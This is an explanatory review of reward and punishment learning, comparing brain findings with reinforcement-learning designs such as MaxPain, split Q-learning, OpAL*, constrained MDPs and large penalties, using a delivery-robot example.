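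Palminteri and colleagues' experiment suggests that the same people can appear to have either one system or two. People chose between pairs of symbols and saw the result of their choice. For some pairs, they also saw what the other symbol would have given them.

The stakes were 50 cents, and the average outcome was +25 cents in a win pair and −25 cents in a loss pair. If people judge each result against that average, a win and an avoided loss both count as +25 cents, and a missed win and a loss both count as −25 cents. This re-centring should be stronger when people see both results, because that makes the average easier to learn.

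The brain scans fit that prediction. When people saw only their own result, the lower striatum responded to wins and the front of the insula responded to losses, as an opponent account predicts. When they saw both results, the response to bad outcomes shifted from the insula to the striatum. A study using only the first condition would therefore have supported separate systems, while one using only the second would have supported a common system. Palminteri and colleagues suggest that people may depend less on a separate punishment system once they know what to expect.

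### What a salience signal can do

A learner could use salience to decide how much to learn from an event. One simple rule multiplies the ordinary update by a salience s:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha s \delta$$

Salience changes the size of a value update, and the sign of the prediction error sets its direction. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and a delivery robot's prediction error δ is −5 after a collision on a street. With a salience of 1, the street's value falls by 0.5, and with a salience of 2, it falls by 1. An unexpectedly good delivery there with an error of +5 and a salience of 2 raises the value by 1.

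Novelty can affect learning in this way. Animals that have often met a cue without consequence are slower to learn about it when it later predicts something, an effect called latent inhibition. In *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition*, Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues link this effect in mice to dopamine in the same area where they had found a response to perceived salience.

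Salience could also determine what people remember. In *DAT genotype modulates striatal processing and long-term memory*, people saw pictures whose category indicated whether they could win money or, in other blocks, whether they could lose it. They took a memory test on the pictures the next day. Expected gains and losses had overlapping effects on memory and brain activity, and both effects varied with a gene that influences how the brain clears dopamine. A shared signal for importance would produce this result, but so could two separate signals that each strengthened memory.

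A shared signal for importance might also speed up responses. Hall, Shahnazian and Krebs (2024), in *Exploring distinct and joint contributions of the locus coeruleus*, asked 38 people to identify the expression on angry, happy and neutral faces. The sex of the face told them whether a correct answer would earn 7 cents. They answered about 10 milliseconds faster when money was available, and about 10 milliseconds faster for angry faces than for neutral ones. When people responded, the region of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons became more active for neutral faces when money was available and for angry faces when it wasn't. The researchers think the region was responding to whatever stood out in each setting. But a photograph of an angry face is a weak punishment, if it is one at all, and scans of such small, deep regions are imprecise.

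None of these uses would let an agent choose what to do from salience alone. Suppose the robot has learned that one street usually leads to a delivery worth +5 and another to a collision worth −5. Both outcomes have a salience of 5, so if the robot prefers high salience, it has no reason to choose the delivery over the collision, and if it prefers low salience, it avoids both. To tell the streets apart, it needs at least the sign of each outcome, and multiplying the sign by the salience gives the ordinary signed reward again.

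## What does an agent gain from separate reward and punishment systems?

An agent gains nothing from storing rewards and harms separately if it learns both in the same way and subtracts one from the other. Some researchers train the punishment store on the worst available action, some change that store's influence as the agent gains experience, and some have the agent rely on whichever store better separates the current options. All of these designs have outperformed single-value agents in simulations, but it is often unclear whether they needed two stores to do so.

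### Learning from the worst next action

The idea of scoring good and bad outcomes on two dimensions is at least twenty years old. In *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*, Okada (2004) argued that a robot that scores both with a single number may have to trade off exploring against using what it already knows. Elfwing and Seymour introduced the best-known design, MaxPain, in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017). They started from Q-learning, a standard algorithm that values each action as if the agent will take the best one available next, and they point out that this best-case prediction doesn't always produce the safest behaviour.

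MaxPain adds a second learner that makes worst-case predictions. It splits each reward r into a positive part, r⁺ = max(r, 0), and a negative part, r⁻ = min(r, 0), and learns a value from each:

$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow Q^+(s,a) + \alpha\left[r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)\right]$$

$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow Q^-(s,a) + \alpha\left[r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)\right]$$

The agent then chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, with w between 0 and 1:

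$$Q(s,a) = w\,Q^+(s,a) + (1-w)\,Q^-(s,a)$$

Suppose a robot on a ledge can stay, for a reward of 0, or jump, for −100. Q-learning learns that jumping is bad, but since the robot can always stay, it values the ledge at 0, and the values of the squares around it don't reflect the drop. The punishment learner values the ledge at −100. With γ at 0.9, it values stepping onto the ledge at −90, and the step before that at −81.

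The warning is useful if the robot doesn't always take the action it rates highest. If it acts at random 10% of the time while exploring, it jumps on 5% of its visits to the ledge, and Q-learning's values don't account for this risk. Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of the mountain car task, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. MaxPain explored and learned better early in training, and behaved more safely. In *Pain*, Seymour suggests that the brain does something similar, with relief values for "what to do" and pain values for "what not to do".

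The drawback is that the agent also avoids places where it would have acted safely. If a parcel worth 10 is on the ledge, a robot that never jumps can collect it at no risk. But with w at 0.5, MaxPain values the step onto the ledge at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so the robot leaves the parcel there. It would collect the parcel only if w were above 0.9. The problem is bigger for a delivery robot, which could drive into someone on almost any street. The punishment value depends on how bad the harm is and how many steps away it is, but not on how likely the robot is to cause it.

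SARSA, another standard algorithm, gives a more proportionate warning with a single reward. It learns from the next action the agent actually takes, including random ones. For the robot that jumps on 5% of visits, SARSA values the ledge at −5 and the step onto it at 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, so the robot collects the parcel. But these values depend on how the agent was behaving when it learned them. *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem for an agent with several objectives, whose behaviour can change drastically when its needs or surroundings change.

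### Softer warnings and robot mazes

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, replaced the choice between best and worst with a sliding scale. Their rule combines the values of all the next actions, where |A| is the number of actions and η sets which ones count most:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} e^{\eta Q(s,a)}\right)$$

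A large positive η gives the best action's value and a large negative η gives the worst one's. Near zero, the rule gives the average. If the robot can either approach the ledge or walk away at each step, its values for approaching are:

| Next action that counts | One step from the ledge | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly the best (η = 0.05) | −12.4 | −4.7 |
| Average | −45 | −20.3 |
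| Mostly the worst (η = −0.05) | −77.6 | −57.8 |
| Worst | −90 | −81 |

In simulations with only penalties, Wang and Uchibe found that the penalties spread effectively through the agent's values only when η was negative, as in the last two rows.

An agent that avoids pain gathers few painful experiences, so its punishment learner has little to learn from. Wang and Uchibe addressed this by sorting experiences into two memories, according to whether a pain-seeking or a reward-seeking policy would have been more likely to take the action. They trained the punishment learner on the memory for the pain-seeking policy. In a simulated maze, a wheeled robot with two memories did better than one with a single memory. Their algorithm, softDMP, builds on Deep MaxPain, a neural network version of MaxPain that mixes a reward-seeking policy with a pain-avoiding one instead of adding values.

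Both versions train the two learners almost independently. A later algorithm called klDMP, from *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, makes each policy a starting point for the other. The reward-seeking policy π⁺ becomes

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) \propto \pi^{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^+(s,a)}$$

where π^avoid is the pain-avoiding policy. Take the shortcut through the market, which earns three parcels, and the quiet road, which earns two. With η at 1, a robot that considers only parcels picks the shortcut 73% of the time. If the pain-avoiding policy would pick it only 20% of the time, the combined figure is 40%. With η at 10 it is over 99.9%, so the pain-avoiding policy hardly matters.

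Early in training, neither policy has learned much, and each can mislead the other. In a grid world with +1 for the goal and −0.1 for a collision, the agents became overconfident, took shortcuts and failed to learn which areas were risky. The remedy was to blend each policy with a uniform one, which picks every action with equal probability.

The main test used a simulated robot in three mazes, with +5 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for a collision. Results were averaged over five runs. The other algorithms were softDMP and two with a single reward: DQN, a neural network version of Q-learning, and SQL, a softer version that averaged over next actions in this test.

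| Algorithm | Reward channels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | One | Longest routes and most collisions |
| SQL | One | Far safer than DQN, but with long routes |
| softDMP | Two | Fast early learning, but collisions varied in the hardest maze |
| klDMP | Two | Slightly slower early on, then steadier, with competitive routes |

SQL improved safety substantially without a punishment channel, just by changing which next actions count. The two-channel agents found shorter routes, which suggests that the split adds something, but the comparison favoured klDMP. The researchers tuned its settings for these experiments and took the other algorithms' settings from earlier work. They also tested only one collision penalty, a tenth the size of the goal reward. DQN may have collided often because that penalty was small, and a designer would first try raising it.

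It is also unclear how much the link between the two policies contributed. The best setting had η at 1,000 and mixed each policy with a uniform one, which had 60% of the weight. With four actions, the pain-avoiding policy could then favour one action over another by at most 3.7 to 1, and a difference of 0.0013 in reward value would cancel that preference. The link therefore has little effect at this setting unless actions have nearly equal reward values, so klDMP's advantage over softDMP may have another cause.

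### Two streams without the worst case

*A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) introduced split Q-learning, in which the reward and punishment streams each update their values using the best next action. Four extra settings control how strongly each stream weights new outcomes and how well it retains old ones. The agent adds the two streams' values to choose an action.

Using the best action for each stream has a strange consequence. Suppose the robot reaches a junction with three routes:

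| Route | Expected reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Market shortcut | 3 | −1 |
| Quiet road | 2 | 0 |
| Motorway | 0 | −10 |

The best total any route achieves is 2, and an ordinary learner values the junction at 2. Split Q-learning adds the 3 from the shortcut to the 0 from the quiet road and gets 3, although no route delivers three parcels without harm. MaxPain, without its weights, adds the 3 and the −10 and gets −7. Both combine parts of different plans, so Split Q-learning values the junction too highly and MaxPain values it too low.

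Lin and colleagues claim that split Q-learning consistently outperforms standard methods, but one of their tables contradicts this. They ran the algorithms on 100 randomly generated gambling problems and compared them in pairs, counting the problems on which each did better. Ordinary Q-learning beat the main version of split Q-learning 63 to 37. MaxPain beat split Q-learning 74 to 26 and Q-learning 53 to 47, though the last result could easily be chance. The problems also can't test MaxPain's main idea, because the player has only one action available after the first choice, so the best and worst next actions are the same.

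The second test was the Iowa Gambling Task, where a player draws cards from two good decks and two bad ones. The best agent was a variant with weakened rewards that Lin and colleagues named after chronic pain. In one version of the task, its average score after 500 draws was about 1,146. The good decks pay an average of 25 per card, so always choosing them should earn about 12,500. If the scores use the same units as the cards, even this agent learned very little.

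In Pac-Man, where the player eats dots in a maze and avoids ghosts, Split Q-learning beat ordinary Q-learning both when the rules stayed fixed and when the researchers randomly switched off, magnified or reversed all the rewards or all the penalties every ten rounds. MaxPain performed poorly, but Lin and colleagues' version chooses the best and worst next actions by a single combined value, which differs from the robot researchers' description. The chronic-pain variant avoided the ghosts too much. It hid in a corner far from them, ignored dots right next to it and lost points for wasted time until its score was very negative.

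Keeping separate estimates of reward and harm may help an agent when the world changes. If roadworks make a street dangerous without affecting deliveries, the agent can revise its estimate of harm and keep its estimate of reward. Agents with separate best-case and worst-case learners have also done better than single-value agents in changing grid worlds. But agents with a single reward can adapt too. In *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026), simulated agents inferred something like pain from their own experience and included it in a single reward. They outperformed standard agents in a 7 × 7 grid where the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps.

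### A fear memory with a variable influence

A single value can hide harm that keeps happening. Suppose a robot does 1 unit of damage to itself every time it uses a rough track. It later finds a customer there worth 3, so the track's value rises from −1 to +2. The new value doesn't show that each trip still damages the robot. If ten trips would wreck it, the robot may break before it has earned much from the customer.

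In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) simulated an agent with two learning systems. The main system learns from rewards and punishments combined. The second, modelled on Pavlovian fear (which makes an animal withdraw from a cue it associates with pain), learns only how much punishment to expect in each place and pushes the agent to withdraw. On the rough track, the second system's estimate would stay at −1 however good the customer was.

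Rewards can't cancel this memory, which Mahajan and colleagues call "un-erasable", but harmless visits can. The fear system learns from prediction errors, so enough of those visits would lower its estimate of the danger.

A weight ω sets how much fear affects the agent's choices. In the flexible version, ω follows Ω, a running average of the size of recent prediction errors δ:

$$\Omega \leftarrow (1-\alpha_\Omega)\,\Omega + \alpha_\Omega|\delta|, \qquad \omega = \min(\kappa\,\Omega,\ 1)$$

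With κ at 6.5, as in the main simulation, an average error of 0.1 gives ω = 0.65, and an average error of 0.02 gives 0.13. The agent is therefore cautious while its prediction errors are large and takes more risks as they shrink. A salience signal could set the weight ω, while other signals carry valence.

The first simulation was a grid with a goal worth +1, painful squares worth −0.1 and a 10% chance of moving the wrong way. Over 1,000 episodes, agents with a fixed ω of 0.5 incurred less pain than those with 0.1 but took more steps. At 0.9, the agents avoided pain so strongly that they pursued the goal poorly, and they did badly on both pain and speed. The flexible agent was almost as safe as those with ω fixed at 0.5 and much faster. Its ω settled at 0.42 instead of falling to zero because the random moves never became predictable.

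A second simulation showed that fear can have a drawback. In a T-shaped maze, the left arm held a reward of 0.1 and the right arm a reward of 1, behind painful squares that carried a penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was slightly better, and an agent without fear visited both about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear increased, the agents learned less about the larger reward. Mahajan and colleagues present this as a soft limit on losses. Whether the limit is a good one depends on whether pain is just a penalty or a sign of damage that later rewards can't repair.

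The flexible version weakens that limit when the agent knows most about the danger. If the rough track does the same damage on every trip, the errors shrink and ω falls towards zero. The robot then relies on its main system, in which the reward from the customer outweighs the damage. So flexible fear protects an agent while it learns, but doesn't stop it from knowingly accepting harm for a reward.

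Mahajan and colleagues also ran a virtual reality experiment in which people chose whether to approach or withdraw from stimuli that could give them a mild electric shock. The flexible model explained their choices and reaction times best. This suggests that the influence of fear changes with uncertainty in people, but the claim that this arrangement is efficient rests on the simulations.

### One signal, two opponent stores

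OpAL*, from Jaskir and Frank, in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning*, has two stores but no separate punishment signal. It extends the OpAL model, in which one prediction error trains both Go (G) and No Go (N). The agent combines them as follows:

$$\text{Act}(a) = \beta(1+\rho)\,G(a) - \beta(1-\rho)\,N(a)$$

A softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. β sets how consistently the agent picks the best option, and ρ, which represents the background dopamine level, sets the relative weight of benefits and costs. The original model kept ρ fixed. OpAL* adds a "meta-critic" that estimates how rewarding the environment is overall, raising ρ where rewards are common and lowering it where they are rare.

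The design is meant to solve a problem that arises when rewards are sparse. Suppose a machine has ten levers. The best pays out 20% of the time and the others 10%, and an ordinary learner starts by valuing each at 0.5. When it tries the best lever, that lever's value falls towards 0.2, below the levers it hasn't tried, so the learner switches to another. It returns to the best lever only after trying the other nine and lowering their values too, which takes longer the more levers there are.

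In OpAL*, each update is proportional to the size of the store it changes, so differences grow. Go becomes good at telling apart options that often pay, and No Go at telling apart options that rarely do. Imagine two poor options whose stores have reached these values:

| | G | N | Act with ρ = 0 | Act with ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better option | 0.4 | 3 | −2.6 | −4.3 |
| Worse option | 0.3 | 4 | −3.7 | −5.85 |

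With β at 1, the agent picks the better option 75% of the time when ρ is 0 and 82% of the time when ρ is −0.5. For two good options, with the G and N values swapped, raising ρ from 0 to +0.5 gives the same improvement.

Jaskir and Frank compared OpAL* with Q-learning, a method that deliberately explores uncertain options, and other models of the same brain circuit. OpAL* did better across a wide range of settings, most clearly when rewards were rare and there were many actions. This advantage depended on combining the opponent stores, the self-reinforcing updates and the changing ρ. With ρ fixed at zero, OpAL* is effectively an ordinary learner with one store. It also rescales its errors and learns more slowly as it becomes more certain, to stop both stores from shrinking to zero as they could in the original model.

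With only two options, an ordinary agent could get the same result by raising β, so OpAL*'s advantage is that it adjusts to an environment whose richness it doesn't know in advance. However, an agent that adjusts this way can choose irrationally between options it learned about in different environments. OpAL* also gives only weak support for treating harm separately, because No Go responds to any outcome that is worse than expected. A designer who wanted the agent to avoid injuries would still have to give it a negative reward for them.

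### Could a single reward do the same?

MaxPain and its successors calculate both reward and punishment from one signed number, so the designer needn't supply a second signal. But they can't separate a reward and a penalty that arrive in the same step. If a robot delivers a parcel worth 1 and hits someone, with a penalty of 10, in the same step, the total is −9, and MaxPain records a punishment of 9 and no reward. Lin and colleagues gave their split agents the two amounts separately, which is more information than an ordinary agent receives.

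Distributional learning is another way to make an agent cautious with a single reward signal. The agent learns the possible returns and their probabilities instead of an average return. The market shortcut has a 90% chance of returning 3 and a 10% chance of returning −7, after a collision. Both routes average 2. But a risk-sensitive agent might compare the average of the worst 20% of outcomes, which is −2 for the shortcut and 2 for the quiet road, and choose the quiet road.

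This handles bad luck well, but not the ledge. A distributional version of Q-learning still assumes that the robot will take the best next action, so it predicts a return of 0 there with certainty. The agent detects the danger only if it learns from its own imperfect behaviour, as SARSA does, or deliberately considers worse actions. Gains can also still hide harms. If the shortcut earned thirteen parcels, even a trip with a collision would total 3, and a risk-sensitive agent would prefer the shortcut to the quiet road. An agent that stored harms separately would still have a record of the collisions and could cap expected harm.

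It's unclear how much of the benefit depends on storing reward and punishment separately, because none of the maze experiments included a risk-sensitive, distributional or constrained agent. A better test would tune every algorithm equally, including the size of the penalty, and compare the harm each did during training at the same level of reward. It would also include an agent with one reward and two value estimates, one best-case and one worst-case. If that agent matched MaxPain, the benefit would come from the worst-case prediction, and separating rewards from punishments would be unnecessary.

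### From brains to software

Most of these designs are inspired by the brain, but the evidence that people have a separate punishment system is mixed. Such a system might exist only because neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and Elfwing and Seymour acknowledge that this could be part of the reason. Software can store −100 as easily as 100, so if that is the only reason, copying the system would solve a problem that computers don't have.

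Evolution could still have found a good use for an arrangement that began as a workaround. Any such benefit would have to appear in agents' performance, so Elfwing and Seymour looked for a computational reason to keep the two predictions separate. But brain research offers little support for the specific features that help the agents. The insula's response to losses doesn't show that the brain predicts the worst available action, because a punishment system that learned in the ordinary way would produce similar brain scans.

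The comparison with animals is more useful as a description of the task. An animal has one body and has to survive while it learns, so pain in its first week matters even if a reckless strategy would bring more reward later. A robot that can break or hurt someone is in much the same position. A program that learns in a simulator can restart after every accident, so early caution may only slow its learning.

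## Can a large enough penalty do the work of a prohibition?

An agent that maximises reward will still cause harm whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. A designer can make the penalty larger than any gain the task could offer, and the best policy then avoids the harm wherever possible. But penalties that large often make agents hard to train. Designers can instead set a limit on the harm, rank avoiding it above reward, or block harmful actions outright.

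### Penalties as prices

With a penalty of 10 per collision, a delivery robot will risk a shortcut through a market to deliver more than one extra parcel. With a penalty of 100, it will still take the shortcut if more than ten extra parcels are waiting. It breaks no rule by doing so, because the designer penalized collisions but didn't prohibit them.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. The penalty sets how much harm the agent may trade for performance, and the resulting harm depends on the task. Lowering the penalty also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, while raising a stated limit is visible to anyone. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences.

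### Limits and multipliers

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning task with a limit on harm. Besides the reward, the agent receives a cost signal, a separate number that measures harm. It has to earn as much expected reward J_R as it can while keeping its expected cost J_C within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

The usual method combines the two in a Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ that can't go below zero:

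$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The multiplier also sets a penalty per unit of cost, but it rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is under it. The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes, and a fixed penalty is the special case where η is zero. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) adjusts the multiplier more slowly than the policy, so that the agent has time to adapt to each new value. Researchers have used the same method to train language models.

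Suppose policy A earns 10 with an expected cost of 0.2, policy B earns 6 at no cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. With a fixed penalty of k per unit of cost, A is worth 10 − 0.2k and B is worth 6. The agent picks A if k is below 20, which breaks the limit, and B if k is above 20, which gives up more reward than necessary. The best solution within the limit is to use each policy half the time, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.1. No fixed penalty singles out this mixture, because even when k is 20, A, B and every mixture of them are worth 6.

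With η at 30, an adjustable multiplier behaves like this:

| Multiplier | Better policy | Cost minus limit | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | +0.1 | 3 |
| 3 | A | +0.1 | 6 |
| … | A | +0.1 | … |
| 18 | A | +0.1 | 21 |
| 21 | B | −0.1 | 18 |
| 18 | A | +0.1 | 21 |

From then on the robot alternates between A and B. Its average behavior over many rounds is the right mixture, but when training stops, the robot is left with either A or B.

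Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) saw this happen in *ReLOAD* when they trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. They damped the swings by doubling the latest gradient and subtracting the previous one. They prove that the final policy then converges in an idealised version of the problem, though the method can fail if only the policy or only the multiplier uses it.

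An ordinary reinforcement learning task always has a best policy that doesn't randomise, but a constrained task may not. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example whose best policy chooses an action with probability two-thirds. Moskovitz and colleagues use "scalarization fallacy" to mean the idea that one can find the right multiplier, fix it and solve the result as an ordinary task.

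With λ at 20, the Lagrangian is 8 for A, for B and for the mixture, and 8 is also the most reward the robot can get within the limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective and Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2019) cites a proof that the right λ gives this maximum in constrained reinforcement learning generally. Setting λ to 20 therefore shows how well the robot can do, but not which policy it should follow.

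A fixed penalty can make the mixture optimal if it applies only to the excess over the limit. Suppose the designer subtracts ρ times the amount by which expected cost exceeds 0.1. For any ρ above 20, using A more than half the time adds more penalty than reward, and using it less gives up reward without reducing the penalty. But this penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so the designer can't apply it to each collision like an ordinary negative reward. *CSPO* (2026) points out that a smooth penalty, such as one on the squared excess, typically matches the constraint exactly only as ρ grows without limit. In the example, squaring the excess leaves the robot 10/ρ over the limit, so even with ρ at 1,000 its expected cost is 0.11.

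Fixed penalties can work even less well with neural networks. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, the task is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90° while keeping sin x at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°, but no fixed penalty coefficient puts the minimum there. With any coefficient below 1 the minimum is at 90°, where sin x is twice the limit, and with any coefficient above 1 it is at 0°, where cos x is at its largest. At exactly 1 those two points tie, and 30° is still worse than both. An adjustable multiplier found the right answer for every limit they tested, as long as they damped its changes enough.

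They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed coefficients they tried hit the target, while the multiplier hit it for a wide range of step sizes. In another task, a network had to set at least half of its parameters to zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one. None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, where the agent also causes harm while it learns. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which is about teaching robots to walk, notes that agents with adjustable multipliers still break their limits somewhat, possibly because the multiplier reacts too late.

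### Is it acceptable to randomise over harm?

If the cost in the example is tyre wear, few people would mind the robot alternating between A and B. But if the cost is the expected number of injuries per day, it is twice the limit on half the days. Someone hurt on one of those days could object that the robot chose between A and B at random when a harmless policy was available.

In defence of the coin toss, the designer had already accepted 0.1 injuries a day. A single route with a reward of 8 and 0.1 expected injuries a day would cause the same expected harm without choosing between routes at random. The objection therefore seems stronger against the limit than against the coin toss. A designer who still dislikes the coin toss can rule out mixtures and use B, which lowers the reward by 2.

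A more serious weakness of a limit on expected cost is that it can permit rare catastrophes. An average limit of 0.1 per trip, for example, allows one trip in a thousand to have a cost of 100. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* and require the probability of failure to be exactly zero.

With a limit of zero, the robot in the example can't use A at all, so the constrained solution is B alone instead of a mixture. Any fixed penalty above 20 also makes B the best choice. A penalty can therefore replace a limit most easily when the limit is as strict as possible.

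### How large is large enough?

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) argue in *ROSARL* that a single reward is enough for safety if the penalty for unsafe states is large enough. They consider tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it minimizes the chance of ending in an unsafe state. Their "Minmax penalty" is the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task rewards.

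Their bound follows from the price argument. Suppose every reward lies between R_min and R_max, and no policy takes more than D steps on average to finish. A riskier policy can then earn at most (R_max − R_min)D more than a safer one. If it is also at least C more likely to end in harm, any penalty above this amount makes the safer policy better:

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

In the example with A and B, the gain was 4 and the extra cost 0.2, so the break-even price was 4/0.2 = 20.

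Nangue Tasse and colleagues call D the diameter of the environment and C its controllability, which measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and +1 and a diameter of 50, the penalty has to exceed 100 if C is 1, and 100,000 if chance decides most of what happens and C is only 0.001. They define C as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies. This is zero if two policies are equally safe, so the bound makes sense only if one ignores such ties. C is also zero if the robot can reduce its risk by ever smaller amounts, for example by turning the wheel slightly, and the formula then gives no finite penalty.

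In the 2023 paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues claimed that the formula was exact and that any smaller penalty would make the optimal policy unsafe. The claim is too strong, because the formula allows for the worst possible trade between reward and harm, which many tasks don't contain. If the dangerous route is also the slow one, for example, a tiny penalty is enough. In a 2024 revision, they say only that the diameter and controllability bound the Minmax penalty. They also show that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does so efficiently for large problems.

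Delay raises the penalty too, if the agent discounts the future. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that receives −K at every step, forever, once it enters an unsafe state. If a mistake can take up to H steps to lead to that state, the agent avoids the mistake when

$$K > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

If rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, K must exceed about 1.9 for a delay of 10 steps and about 193 for a delay of 50.

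In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty as it learns. The agent tracks the highest and lowest state values it has estimated so far and uses the difference as the penalty. If they are 8 and −3, the penalty is 11. This estimate leaves out controllability, but in an unpredictable environment each accidental harm tends to lower the estimated values and so increase the penalty.

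They tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI, where a robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. They changed the task so that touching a hazard ended the episode. Over ten runs, the robot with the learned penalty failed far less often than an ordinary agent and two constrained ones, although it earned less reward. The constrained agents often hit hazards even though their cost limit was zero. This is evidence against assuming that a constraint is safer in practice, though the two constrained methods date from 2017 and 2019.

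The result was weaker in the original task, where the episode continues after a collision. The robot still spent less time in hazards than the others, but it struggled to earn reward while avoiding them. A delivery robot often keeps working after causing harm, so this version may be closer to its situation. The penalty also treats all unsafe states alike, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same method and emphasises that it adds no settings for the designer to tune.

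### Why very large penalties go wrong

A penalty can be large enough in theory and still produce a bad agent. Suppose each trip along a street has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, with a penalty of 100,000. The penalty averages 100 per trip, but nearly every trip has none, and the standard deviation is about 3,160. The robot needs about ten million trips to estimate the street's value to within roughly one parcel. Until then, it can't reliably tell a street with three parcels from an equally dangerous street with two.

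*CSPO* warns that large penalty coefficients can make gradients noisier and agents too cautious. A neural network makes this worse because it uses the same parameters for many situations, so one error of −100,000 can change the estimated values of streets unrelated to the collision. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) likewise warns that very large rewards for meeting a requirement at the end of a task can cause numerical instability and crowd out other objectives.

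The robot may also learn to stay in the depot. Early in training it drives badly and collides often, so every trip looks much worse than staying put, which scores zero. It then never gets the practice it needs to drive safely, much like the learners in Denrell and March's hot stove effect.

A suitable penalty size also depends on the units of reward and cost. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reduced the cost of falling into a hole and then needed a larger penalty coefficient to get similar behaviour.

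Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* shows how hard it can be to find a good value. It reports on agents in SafeLife, a benchmark in which an agent moves through a grid of living patterns and should avoid disturbing the ones that aren't part of its task. The researchers varied the penalty for these side effects and scored each agent by

$$75 \times \text{reward} + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200 \times \text{side effects}$$

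An agent that earns half the reward in 500 steps scores 50 before side effects are counted. A side-effect measure of 0.25 reduces that score to zero, the same score as an agent that does nothing for 1,000 steps.

When the task was to create patterns, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than an agent that never moved. Some earned a fairly high reward and others had few side effects, but none did both. The ranking depends partly on the weight of 200, which the benchmark's designers chose.

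Removing patterns was easier, and most agents scored well. Small penalties all gave about the same result. Once the coefficient reached about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to nearly zero because the agents had stopped doing the task. This resembles the switch from A to B at a penalty of 20, except that safety improved only after performance had fallen, and in between both were poor. An agent with the best policy for its penalty would never lose reward without reducing side effects, so these agents had failed to learn well.

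In the third task, the agents had to reach an exit and could pass through fragile green patterns or robust yellow ones. Larger penalties tended to reduce side effects, but no penalty reliably taught the agents to go through the yellow patterns. A constraint on side effects might not have helped either, because the agents hadn't learned to tell the two kinds of pattern apart.

### Ranking harm above reward

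A designer can avoid choosing the size of a penalty by putting the objectives in strict order. The agent first finds the policies with the least expected harm, then picks the one among them with the most reward. This ordering is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words by their first letter, then by their second. Joar Skalse and colleagues developed reinforcement learning algorithms for it in 2022. The agent won't accept more expected harm for any amount of reward, and because it estimates harm and reward separately, a huge penalty doesn't obscure the reward from parcels.

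The weakness appears when no useful policy is perfectly safe:

| Policy | Reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet road | 6 | 0.0001 |
| Market | 10 | 0.2 |

A strict ordering keeps the robot in the depot, because even one chance in 10,000 of harm outweighs any number of parcels. Reward affects the choice only between policies that tie on harm, and exact ties are rare when the agent estimates harm from experience, so noise in the estimates may decide which of two almost equally safe streets it takes. A penalty above Nangue Tasse and colleagues' bound has the same effect, since it also makes the smallest reduction in risk worth any loss of reward.

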